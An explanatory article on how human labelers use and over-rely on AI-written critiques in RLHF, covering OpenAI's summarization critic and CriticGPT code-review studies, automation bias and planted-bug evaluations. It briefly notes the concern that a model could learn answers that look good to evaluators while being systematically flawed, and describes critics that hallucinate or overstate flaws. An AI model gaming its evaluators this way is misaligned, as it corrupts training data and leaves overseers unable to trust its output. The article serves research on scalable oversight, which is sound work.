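# How human labelers use and over-rely on AI-written critiques

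## How labelers work with AI-written critiques

Companies that build AI assistants pay people called labelers (also raters, annotators or contractors) to judge the assistants' answers, and use the judgments as training data. A labeler might read a summary of an article, a block of code or a reply to a factual question, and record how good it is or which of two answers is better. This record is called a preference label. Since about 2022, researchers have experimented with showing labelers critiques written by another language model, the critic. A critique states one or more flaws in the answer. A labeler who works with the critic's output in view forms a human-critic team. Researchers hope the team will notice flaws the labeler would have missed, but worry that the labeler will accept the critic's mistakes.

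### From ratings to a trained assistant

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. They first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers to questions. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one stage in training a commercial assistant, and Lambert says developers use it for the qualities that are hardest to quantify.

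The reward model usually learns from pairs. For a question *x* and two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer, *r* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

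The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is good. If labelers compare two programs and pick the tidier one, which has a security hole that none of them noticed, the reward model scores that program higher and the last step trains the assistant to write more like it. Flaws that labelers consistently miss do more harm than occasional carelessness, because random mistakes average out over enough data. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model could learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expect the problem to grow as models improve, because at some point even seasoned experts will be unable to judge the output reliably.

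### How the critique reaches the labeler

Both of those teams worked at OpenAI, and they put the critique on the labeler's screen in different ways.

Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a question about a text and a summary that answered it, and asked them to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. In the assisted version, labelers also saw a list of up to eight critiques from the critic, ordered by the critic's own estimate of how helpful each one was, which was shown as a score. A "use" button copied a suggestion into the labeler's own critique, where the labeler could edit it. The labeler's critique started out blank, so a suggestion was recorded only if the labeler picked it.

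McAleese and colleagues, working on code, reversed the default by giving labelers a review form already filled in with the critic's critique, each comment attached to a quoted piece of the code. Labelers could keep, reword or delete these comments and add their own. They could also run the code and consult reference manuals. A claim in a pre-filled critique stays unless somebody removes it, so a labeler who changes nothing endorses the whole critique.

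In the third arrangement, the labeler sees a critique alongside an answer and rates the answer without writing a critique. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one labeler had called flawless, picked those in which the critic reported a problem, and asked for a new rating with the critique shown. In another experiment, they showed labelers two solutions to a hard programming problem, with critiques of both, and gave them 20 minutes to decide which one worked, without running the code.

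This last arrangement is closest to the training loop because it produces a preference label. It is also the hardest to study. Researchers can't tell from a rating which of the critic's claims the labeler believed, but they can go through an edited critique and count what the labeler kept and struck out. Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons between answers, found that detecting effects took far more labeling, and moved to critique-writing. Their main results therefore concern the flaws labelers report more than the choices they make.

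### What a critique contains

One of McAleese and colleagues' samples concerns a request for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's answer, shortened, came to this:

```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("Outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
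```

The critic correctly objected to `startswith()`, which creates a serious flaw here. The check looks only at the opening characters of the path, so it accepts a file in a neighbouring directory called `/safedir_old`.

The critic also objected that the function opens files only for reading. This is a nitpick, a complaint that is true but trivial, because the request never mentioned writing to files. The critic made it sound more serious by mentioning vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their critic sometimes overstates how severe an issue is.

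The remaining type is a hallucinated flaw, which a critique reports but the answer does not have. For example, a critique of the same code might say, "An attacker can escape the directory with `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because the check ignores the two dots." This sounds just like the first complaint, but it is false because the call to `os.path.abspath()` has already reduced that path to `/etc/passwd`, which the check rejects.

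A single critique can include a real bug, a nitpick and a hallucinated flaw, which makes critiques hard to grade. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that catches a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that offers two minor quibbles and no errors. They had labelers score each property separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Labelers rated how comprehensive the critique was, meaning that it left out no clear and severe flaw, and whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw.

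### Checking a flaw and finding one

Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one, and the method depends on this. The clearest example is one of their artificial tasks, in which a model must add 505579 and 900050. The model answers 1505629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4. Anyone can confirm this by checking only a column or two of the sum.

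Saunders and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they take. For many problems, a proposed solution is quick to check even though nobody knows a quick way to find one. They liken the labeler to a computer with limited time and the model to one without limits. Without help, a labeler has to rule out every possible flaw before approving an answer. With a critic, the labeler only has to recognize a flaw the critic has found, and an answer counts as good if the labeler would accept no possible critique of it as valid. This standard works only if the critic finds a flaw whenever one exists and labelers reject false critiques.

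The second condition fails for some claims, such as those about code that calls an unfamiliar library. McAleese and colleagues' labelers reported a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes still lacked the knowledge a task required, such as knowledge of particular libraries. In another of the published samples, a critique of an encryption function includes a warning that importing a library under the name `Crypto` risks a collision with an older, insecure one. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in that critique describes a hallucinated flaw, and leave readers to work out which. Someone who has never used the library cannot tell from the code alone whether the collision warning is correct.

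Long source texts also make some critiques harder to check. A labeler can check a claim that a summary contradicts the third paragraph by reading that paragraph, but has to read the whole text to check a claim that it never mentions something. Saunders and colleagues chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words for their experiment with labelers, and told the labelers to read only as much as they needed. In their samples, the critic's critiques of one summary of a short story included claims that the story gave no evidence of a woman's anger and that it never mentioned a man's wish to ease the conversation. The critic gave these claims similar helpfulness scores, 0.92 and 0.89, but a labeler accepted the first and rejected the second.

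Facts about the world are even harder to check, because the evidence is not on the screen. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people used online research to judge whether single AI-written sentences were accurate. Unaided raters got through about 25 sentences an hour, or under two and a half minutes each. Checking a critique's claim that a date or dosage is wrong can take as much research as checking the original answer, and then the critique helps only by showing the labeler where to look.

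### Relying too much and too little

Jain and colleagues separate two ways of misusing assistance. Over-reliance means doing worse with assistance than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance means still judging wrongly on items where the assistant is right. Because over-reliance is defined by comparison with unaided work, it doesn't include a labeler who errs along with the critic but would have erred alone too. Under-reliance is a plain error rate, so it also includes labelers who never understood the critic's point.

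A labeler who over-relies on a critic can accept a false claim it made or miss a flaw because the critic missed it. Researchers who study automation in medicine and aviation call these commission errors and omission errors, and Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 medical students in Australia a simulated prescribing system and a series of patients, each with one medicine on the list that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. The students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of scenarios with these faulty alerts, compared with 49% without any alerts. They wrongly withheld a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios with faulty alerts, compared with 7% without alerts. They made these errors even though the researchers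 had told them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and had built a drug reference into the system.

The rates for medical students using a drug chart may not apply to labelers using critiques, but the distinction between hallucinated and overlooked flaws does. A labeler who checks every comment in a critique has a chance of catching a hallucinated flaw. To catch a flaw that the critic overlooked, the labeler has to search for flaws as if there were no critique, and saving labelers from that search was much of the reason for having a critic.

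Two biases make labelers more prone to these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) apply both concepts to people who evaluate AI answers, and argue that evaluators are more likely to defer too much to a system when they believe it knows more than they do. Labelers often have good reason to believe this.

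### When assistance pays

Whether a critic helps on balance depends on how often it is right and on what labelers do in each case. Let *c* be the share of items on which the critic is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy with assistance} = c \times (\text{accuracy when the critic is right}) + (1 - c) \times (\text{accuracy when it is wrong})$$

In an invented example, labelers working alone judge 70% of items correctly. With a critic, they judge 85% correctly where the critic is right and 45% where it is wrong. They therefore under-rely on 15% of the items where the critic is right, and over-reliance lowers their accuracy by 25 points on the items where it is wrong. If the critic is right on 80% of items, their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77%, seven points higher than working alone. If it is right on 60%, their accuracy is 69%, one point lower than working alone. They break even when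 the critic is right on 62.5% of items (*c* = 0.625).

So a critic that is right more than half the time can still make labels worse. A critic can also help labelers on easy material and hurt the same labelers on hard material, even if their habits don't change, because *c* is lower on hard material.

The invented case assumes for simplicity that unaided labelers do equally well on both groups of items, but the items the AI gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. Jain and colleagues found that, on the sentences where their AI was least confident, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Replacing the flat 70% with these two figures, while keeping the invented aided figures, lowers the break-even point to about 0.55. It drops because unaided labelers are already less accurate on the items where the critic fails, so a wrong critique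 lowers their accuracy by less. The formula also requires a single verdict per item. A critique that makes one true complaint and one false one is neither right nor wrong as a whole, so researchers have to choose whether to count verdicts or individual claims.

Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues think AI critics already help labelers, who report more flaws in summaries and code when they have a critique and remove some of the critic's false claims. Recchia and colleagues question whether critiques still help when labelers cannot check the claims themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 labelers on subjective tasks, in which the labels shifted toward the AI's suggestions. Jain and colleagues think much depends on what the assistant shows. Quotations from sources helped their raters, but seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or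 confidence led them to over-rely on the AI.

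## The case that critiques help: summarization

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large test of whether AI-written critiques help people evaluate AI answers. Their critic was a fine-tuned GPT-3-style model that newer models superseded long ago, so the results are a poor guide to how well critics perform today. They are still the main evidence on how labelers use a list of critiques of a summary. Saunders and colleagues also checked whether the extra flaws that labelers reported were real.

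### Six labelers for every question

The task was topic-based summarization, in which each summary covers only the aspect of a passage relevant to a question, such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?" The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. Labelers had also written the questions, with instructions to pick topics that took more than a keyword search to summarize. They usually added one topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the correct answer was "No answer".

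Saunders and colleagues trained one model to answer the questions and to criticize the answers. It learned to criticize summaries by imitating about 15,000 critiques that labelers wrote, each meant to name one specific problem. It also learned from about 42,000 human judgments of whether a critique was helpful. The helpfulness score next to each suggested critique is the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the critique is helpful, divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

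Each question in the experiment had three answers. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. For the misleading answer, the labeler aimed for a severe flaw that would take readers a long time to spot, and also wrote the critique that a careful reviewer ought to produce. These planted flaws varied a lot in subtlety. In a summary of the duties of two Azerbaijani government bodies, the labeler copied the honest answer and replaced "police service" with "judges". But two of the ten misleading answers that Saunders and colleagues print as samples are just "No answer" to a question the passage covers.

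Labelers judged each of the three kinds of answer with and without the critic. Six labelers worked on each question, one for each of these six conditions, and none had seen the passage before. The critic's suggestions, up to eight per answer, came from sampling it at eight levels of randomness and removing duplicates.

The labelers had no time limit and were supposed to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. That target is hard to reconcile with the instruction to read only as much of the passage as they needed, since a labeler who skips part of the passage can't know what the summary left out. Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect, and marked the severity and type of each flaw they reported.

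### More flaws in about the same time

Assisted labelers reported about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of answer. Most of the increase came from minor flaws and from complaints that the summary left something out. The numbers of major flaws, critical flaws and inaccuracies also rose somewhat.

Most of the flaws on the assisted labelers' lists came from the critic. They adopted roughly as many suggestions as unassisted labelers found flaws in total, so if their lists were 50% longer, they wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as the unassisted group did. Some suggestions probably saved them from typing out flaws they had already noticed, while others may have led them to stop searching early. The totals don't show how large each effect was.

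An earlier test by Saunders and colleagues varied the number of suggestions and recorded the time per answer:

| Suggestions shown | Minutes per answer | Flaws reported per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

With eight suggestions, labelers reported 77% more flaws than with none and took the same amount of time. This gain was larger than in the main experiment. With four suggestions, they may have been slightly faster, but the half-minute difference is barely larger than its standard error. In the main experiment, assisted labelers took a little longer overall. Each extra flaw was associated with about one more minute of work, and the difference in time disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of flaws reported.

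Steady labeling time is good for anyone paying for labels, but it leaves labelers little time to check the suggestions. At 250 words a minute, the passages in the main experiment take 6 to 12 minutes to read. If the passages in the earlier test were similar in length, labelers with eight suggestions spent about six minutes reading, checking the suggestions and writing. They had up to eight more claims to consider than the unassisted group and no more time, so they must have spent less time on something else.

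Assistance also made labelers harsher. Unassisted labelers found a flaw in 54% of the model's answers and gave them an average rating of 5.6. Assisted labelers found a flaw in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Nobody knew the correct ratings, however, so it's unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

Two of the published samples show the difference. In the first, an honest summary of a short story describes a man looking for his coworker "at the court". The unassisted labeler gave it 7 and reported no flaws, while the assisted labeler adopted the critic's correction that the two men work at a golf course, and gave it 5. The second is the model's answer to a question about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unassisted labeler again gave 7 and the assisted labeler 5, but the only flaw the assisted labeler listed was that the answer doesn't call the Treasury the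 government's finance department. This is a nitpick at best, since the question was about the Treasury's responsibilities, and the critic's helpfulness score for it was only 0.17.

### The planted flaws

The lists might be longer and the ratings lower because clicking a button takes less effort than writing a sentence, so labelers reported trivial flaws that they would otherwise have noticed and let pass. Labelers might also have accepted complaints that are wrong. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, noting that a count of flaws can't distinguish a good critique of a bad answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

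The labeler who wrote each misleading answer reviewed other labelers' critiques of it, checked whether any of them covered the planted flaw, and judged whether each critique was valid. The results below cover only the misleading answers.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
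| Invalid critiques per answer (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The first row is the study's best evidence that critics help. Labelers who notice a severe flaw have every reason to report it, with or without a button, so convenience doesn't easily explain the increase from 27% to 45%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half standard errors. Labelers found planted flaws two-thirds more often, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%.

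A commentary on the Alignment Forum, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, also treats this as the cleanest of the paper's evaluations. The commentator, who used to work with the OpenAI team, was less impressed by how the experiment controlled for time, and describes the assistance overall as "a little bit helpful". He considered the results promising but not yet convincing evidence that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

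Even with the critic, labelers missed 55% of the planted flaws. Part of the reason may be that labelers saw only the critiques, and the critic couldn't put everything it detected into words. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In one, the model used its own estimate of whether each summary was flawed. In the other, the model criticized each summary and people judged how serious the critiques were. The model's own estimate picked better summaries, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. A model can therefore have some indication that a summary is flawed without producing a critique that shows a labeler why.

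### What the flat validity rate hides

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, falling from 73% to 71%. This sounds as if the critic introduced almost no errors, but the share applies to a much longer list. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives the total, and subtracting the valid ones leaves the invalid ones:

$$\text{without the critic: } \frac{0.62}{0.73} - 0.62 \approx 0.23 \qquad \text{with the critic: } \frac{0.96}{0.71} - 0.96 \approx 0.39$$

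Invalid critiques per answer therefore rose by about 70%, while valid ones rose by 55%. Labelers gained about two valid critiques for every additional invalid one. The inputs are rounded and have sizable standard errors, so these figures are approximate.

Two to one is a good ratio if someone reads the critiques afterwards and can ignore the bad ones. It is worse if the critiques feed directly into a rating, because a false complaint can lower a rating that was correct. The check also covered only flawed answers, so it didn't measure how often labelers accept a false complaint about a flawless answer, which is where a hallucinated flaw would do the most damage. Saunders and colleagues made the critic produce critiques even when an answer was perfect.

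In one sample, the assisted labeler adopted both a sound critique and a doubtful one. The question was what the text says about Andrew Birkin's character, and the planted flaw was a claim that he had moved into a silver bus. The unassisted labeler wrote only that the summary misconstrued certain details. The assisted labeler adopted the critic's precise complaint about the bus, which had a helpfulness score of 0.87, but also adopted "The last sentence is not relevant", which scored 0.10. The last sentence suggests that Birkin may be generous because he is a trustee of a children's charity, which seems relevant to a question about his character.

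### Who decided what was valid

The labelers who judged validity had read the passage and written an honest summary of it, and they knew exactly where the planted flaw was. They could therefore judge well whether another labeler had found it, so the 27% and 45% figures are fairly trustworthy.

Their verdicts on all the other critiques are weaker evidence. These judges came from the same group of labelers whose critiques the critic had learned to imitate. If the group tended to demand details that didn't matter, the critic would have learned to do the same, and the judges would have approved. Some of them were also judging complaints about their own honest work. In the Azerbaijan example, the misleading answer is the honest one with a small substitution, so any complaint about the unchanged text applies equally to the honest answer. The author of that answer might reject such a complaint too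 readily.

The authors accepted only 73% of the critiques that unassisted labelers wrote themselves. Some of the rejected critiques must have been plain mistakes, but others probably reflect disagreement about what a summary should include. Labelers in the same project agreed only about 75% of the time about which critique was more helpful.

People did no better at marking errors in text in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Researchers checked error annotations without knowing whether a model or a person had made them, and judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the people's to be correct. Unassisted human criticism is often wrong, so similar validity rates with and without an AI critic don't show that either set of critiques was accurate.

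### What an unedited critique shows

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted. This rate doesn't show how often they checked the suggestions, because a labeler could leave one unchanged either after finding it correct or without looking at the passage at all.

Labelers could also leave out a false suggestion by not clicking on it, so editing was useful only for suggestions that were partly right or too vague. In the ten published samples, which cover 30 answers, assisted labelers adopted 38 suggestions and edited six of them. Five edits added information, such as the facts behind a bare "The answer is incorrect." In the sixth, a labeler replaced the detail that a character was a con artist with a different detail about his past. None of these edits clearly corrects a false claim.

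The suggestions that labelers passed over would be a better sign of scrutiny. In the earlier test, labelers were offered eight suggestions and reported an average of 1.31 flaws, including those they found themselves, so they weren't accepting the whole list. But many suggestions repeated each other. In a separate sample of the critic's output, four of the eight critiques of a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family were about its failure to name her children. A labeler who adopts one of those four rejects the other three without questioning any of them.

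Labelers don't seem to have relied on the critic's helpfulness score either. Of the 38 adopted suggestions in the samples, 20 scored below 0.5, and one scored 0.04. We can't tell from this what labelers relied on instead, and the samples include only questions on which every assisted labeler adopted at least one suggestion.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a later study of a different task, gives another reason not to read too much into a low editing rate. Annotators reviewed AI-generated entries for tables of emissions data, and some had to supply a correction whenever they marked an entry as wrong. This group made significantly fewer corrections than the others and let more errors through, although it also made fewer needless changes. Some people apparently avoid reporting an error when reporting it means more work. Labelers using a critic could similarly adopt a half-right suggestion unchanged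 because rewriting it takes effort.

### Quotations next to the critiques

If labelers accept invalid critiques because checking takes too long, an obvious remedy is to make checking faster. Saunders and colleagues retrained the critic to support its critiques with quotations from the summary, the passage or both. When a labeler clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted the quoted text and provided buttons to scroll to it.

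The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute per answer but didn't change how many flaws they reported. A much cruder tool, which highlighted the longest stretches of wording that a critique shared with the text, saved nearly as much time. Most of the benefit seems to have come from helping labelers find their place in the text, which doesn't require working out why a quotation matters.

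The time saved suggests that labelers were looking up at least some of the claims, since a shortcut to the passage wouldn't save time for someone who never consults it. The test didn't measure whether they accepted fewer invalid critiques, which matters most for over-reliance. A quotation also can't show that a passage never mentions something.

Highlighting has since become a practical tool for labeling. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators checked facts in summaries with the most similar quarter of the source sentences highlighted. They saw no AI verdicts by default. On difficult cases they could consult language models, but they had to use at least three and then decide for themselves.

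### How much carries over to newer models

Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept and gave several reasons for caution, the most important being that the task was easy. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, says that people understand topic-based summarization well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The labelers could have found most of these flaws by reading more carefully, and the paper itself describes the method as using models to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful". That is a real benefit, but the long-term purpose of the research is to help people judge work that is beyond them.

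The critic had also learned only by imitation, so Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Training a critic with reinforcement learning to win labelers' approval could make its critiques more useful but also make its false ones more convincing. The 2022 experiment didn't test how labelers would cope with such a critic.

The OpenAI team released the data from the experiment, including the suggestions each labeler saw, the ones they adopted, their ratings and the planted flaws. Researchers could use it to test, for example, whether labelers adopted suggestions near the top of the list regardless of quality, but no outside analysis of it seems to have appeared. Other researchers did use the separate collection of human-written critiques in *RL4F* (2023), which trained a model on 14,230 of them to give feedback that helps another model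 repair its answers.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The results could differ, partly because summaries have improved so much. In the 2026 study of conversation summaries, human-written reference summaries scored below those of even the weakest small model tested. When fewer summaries have serious flaws, a critic that always produces eight critiques will offer a larger share of nitpicks and false complaints, even if it is better at finding real flaws. Some newer models also still over-report errors. On one set of summaries in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors, while GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked only 85.

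Results from related tasks are mixed. Jain and colleagues used the most similar design, giving nine forms of assistance to separate groups of raters, but their raters checked facts rather than looking for flaws in summaries. Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from the assistance they tested. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people checking the results of research papers, and found that AI assistance brought no measurable advantage and was associated with detecting fewer major errors.

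In a pilot reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The pilot is far too small to settle anything, but it suggests that a shared critique could draw ratings together. If so, labelers may agree more without being more accurate. The 2022 experiment couldn't detect this effect because only one labeler judged each answer with the critic's help.

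The most direct successor is the 2024 code experiment by McAleese and colleagues. Bugs in code are easier to verify than omissions from a summary, and this time the researchers trained the critic with RLHF.

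## The case that labelers correct the critic: code review

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4. The model has long since been superseded, but the experiment's data on the labelers still matter. The labelers started from a pre-filled critique, so the researchers could count rejections directly, which the summary experiment didn't allow.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

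The experiment used two collections of Python code with known bugs, both from the stream of requests and answers that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. For the first collection, labelers took code that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. One request was for a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists:

```python
return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # before
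return [[]] * n                 # after
```

For *n* = 3, both lines return `[[], [], []]`, so someone who runs the function and glances at the output will see nothing wrong. But the second line repeats a single list three times, which means that adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

The labelers had a critic available while they planted the bugs, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this requirement strictly, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers.

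The second collection consists of ChatGPT's own mistakes. In each case, a labeler doing ordinary rating work had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs are more realistic than the planted ones, but they tend to be less severe and easier for people to spot.

Neither collection is a good sample of the bugs that matter most for training, the ones that labelers consistently miss. The natural collection contains only flaws that a labeler caught. The planted bugs include some that most people would miss, but people invented them, and ChatGPT's own mistakes may look quite different. CriticGPT also learned mainly from planted bugs, and in its basic form it tended to leave out types of error that were rare among them.

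### How labelers wrote and rated the critiques

Labelers spent about 50 minutes on a typical critique, compared with about six minutes per summary in one of the 2022 tests. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because it wasn't in English or was broken. They seldom declined because the code was too difficult for them, although the researchers later concluded that it sometimes was.

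Labelers from the same pool then rated the critiques, but never their own. They saw four critiques of the same code together, with a description of the known bug, and didn't know whether a person, a model or a team had written each one. On the question about hallucinated flaws, for example, 1 meant the critique had none, 4 meant the rater was unsure, and 7 meant it had at least one.

McAleese and colleagues relied heavily on comparisons within each group of four, because raters are more consistent when they judge critiques side by side. A critique that scores 2 for comprehensiveness beats one that scores 1, even though both are poor. The researchers summarized these wins and losses as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one side wins:

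$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to winning 76%. The reward model's formula uses the same curve on a different scale. Like that formula, the point lead doesn't show whether either critique is good.

### Labelers deleted often and added rarely

When labelers received a pre-filled critique, they often left some comments unchanged and removed others. They edited comments less often and rarely added their own.

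CriticGPT at its usual setting made four comments per critique on average. In McAleese and colleagues' chart, no action averages more than about two per critique, so labelers kept at most about two comments unchanged and edited or removed the rest. They removed more than they edited, so they removed at least roughly one comment in four.

That is good evidence against the simplest fear about pre-filled critiques, that labelers would approve them unchanged. Deleting a comment takes some effort, and these labelers did it regularly. But the count doesn't show whether they deleted the right comments. They may have removed nitpicks, which a labeler can recognize without checking anything, and left plausible false claims.

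The low number of additions is less reassuring, because it means that the team's findings depended mostly on what the critic had found. When a labeler adds nothing, any bug the critic missed stays out of the team's critique. Some labelers probably looked for more bugs and found none, but others may have treated the pre-filled critique as the full list.

A critic may also detect flaws that it leaves out of its critique, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. The pattern for code was less clear. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics can apparently catch bugs that a model trained only to give a verdict misses. The researchers left open how many flaws critics detect but leave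 out.

### What the team gained, and over whom

Teams of labelers and CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques substantially more often than labelers alone, but not more often than CriticGPT alone. Labelers alone made false and trivial claims least often, CriticGPT alone made them much more often, and the teams fell in between. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT, which lacked CriticGPT's special training, to write critiques, it made such claims more often than CriticGPT did.

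Labelers working with a critic found more real bugs than labelers working alone, but they also made more false claims. They made fewer false claims than the critic did alone, but didn't find more bugs.

The raters also gave each critique an overall score, with instructions to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. On the natural bugs, the results were as follows:

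| Comparison | How often the first was preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over labeler alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Team over labeler alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends only about one standard error either way, so it is much narrower than the usual 95% interval. The teams' lead over unassisted labelers is still more than four standard errors from an even split. The critic's lead over the same labelers is 2.4 points larger than the teams', which is well within the margin of error. These ratings therefore provide no evidence that editing improved the critic's output overall, but they don't rule it out, because the table doesn't compare the teams with the critic directly.

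OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states the result in the second row more strongly, saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is the share of comparisons in which another labeler preferred the assisted labeler's critique. It doesn't show that assisted labelers were more often right about whether the code worked.

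Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, compared with 63% on natural bugs. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. Labelers had already caught every natural bug, which made that set unusually favorable to people.

### Beyond the critic's own trade-off

A critic can nearly always find more bugs by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw. The critics that hallucinated most tended to catch the most bugs. So if a labeler working with a critic makes fewer false claims than the critic alone, that doesn't by itself show that the labeler improved on the critic, because the critic could have done the same by making fewer claims.

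To compare them fairly, the researchers needed to know how CriticGPT would do at different lengths. They had it write many candidate critiques of the same code, and a reward model scored each one for quality. They then picked the candidate with the highest total of

$$\text{quality score} + m \times \text{number of comments}$$

Here *m* is a bonus for each comment. Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a quality score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.5. With *m* = 0.1, the shorter one scores higher, 2.2 to 2.0. With *m* = 0.3, the longer one does, 3.0 to 2.6. Raising *m* therefore produces longer critiques that catch more problems but also contain more false claims, without retraining. The researchers tried four values of *m* and plotted a curve of comprehensiveness against avoidance of nitpicks and hallucinated flaws.

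Some invented figures show what it means to be beyond that curve:

| | Comprehensive | Contains a false or trivial claim |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, short setting | 45% | 30% |
| Critic, medium setting | 60% | 50% |
| Critic, long setting | 70% | 65% |
| Team | 60% | 38% |

The team in this example is less comprehensive than the critic at its long setting and makes more false or trivial claims than the critic at its short setting. But to be as comprehensive as the team, the critic has to accept a 50% rate of such claims, compared with the team's 38%, so no setting of *m* lets it match the team on both measures. The real teams were also beyond the critic's curve, though the differences were moderate. The whole chart spans roughly 120 Elo points on comprehensiveness and 150 on avoiding false and trivial claims, so even between the two ends of either scale, the better source would win only about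 two comparisons in three.

This result is the best evidence in the experiment that labelers used judgment. Suppose that a critique has four comments and that each has an independent 15% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Deleting one comment at random lowers this to 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, so the team would seem to hallucinate less even if the labeler had checked nothing. But if only one of the four comments identifies the severe bug, random deletion removes it a quarter of the time, making the critique less comprehensive. Random deletion therefore reduces hallucinations at the expense of comprehensiveness, much as a lower value of *m* does. To end up beyond the curve, labelers had to remove bad comments more often than good ones, or add good ones, and they seldom added any.

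There are two reasons for caution. The researchers plotted the curve only for natural bugs, which are easier for people to recognize, so it doesn't show whether labelers filter as well when bugs are subtle. The chart also combines nitpicks with hallucinated flaws, so labelers could have moved beyond the curve partly by deleting true but petty comments. That can't be the full explanation, because the researchers counted hallucinated flaws separately and found fewer in the teams' critiques than in CriticGPT's.

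### How many false claims are worth accepting

McAleese and colleagues don't know which point on the curve is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of preference labels with the critic at each setting and train an assistant on each set, which they considered too expensive.

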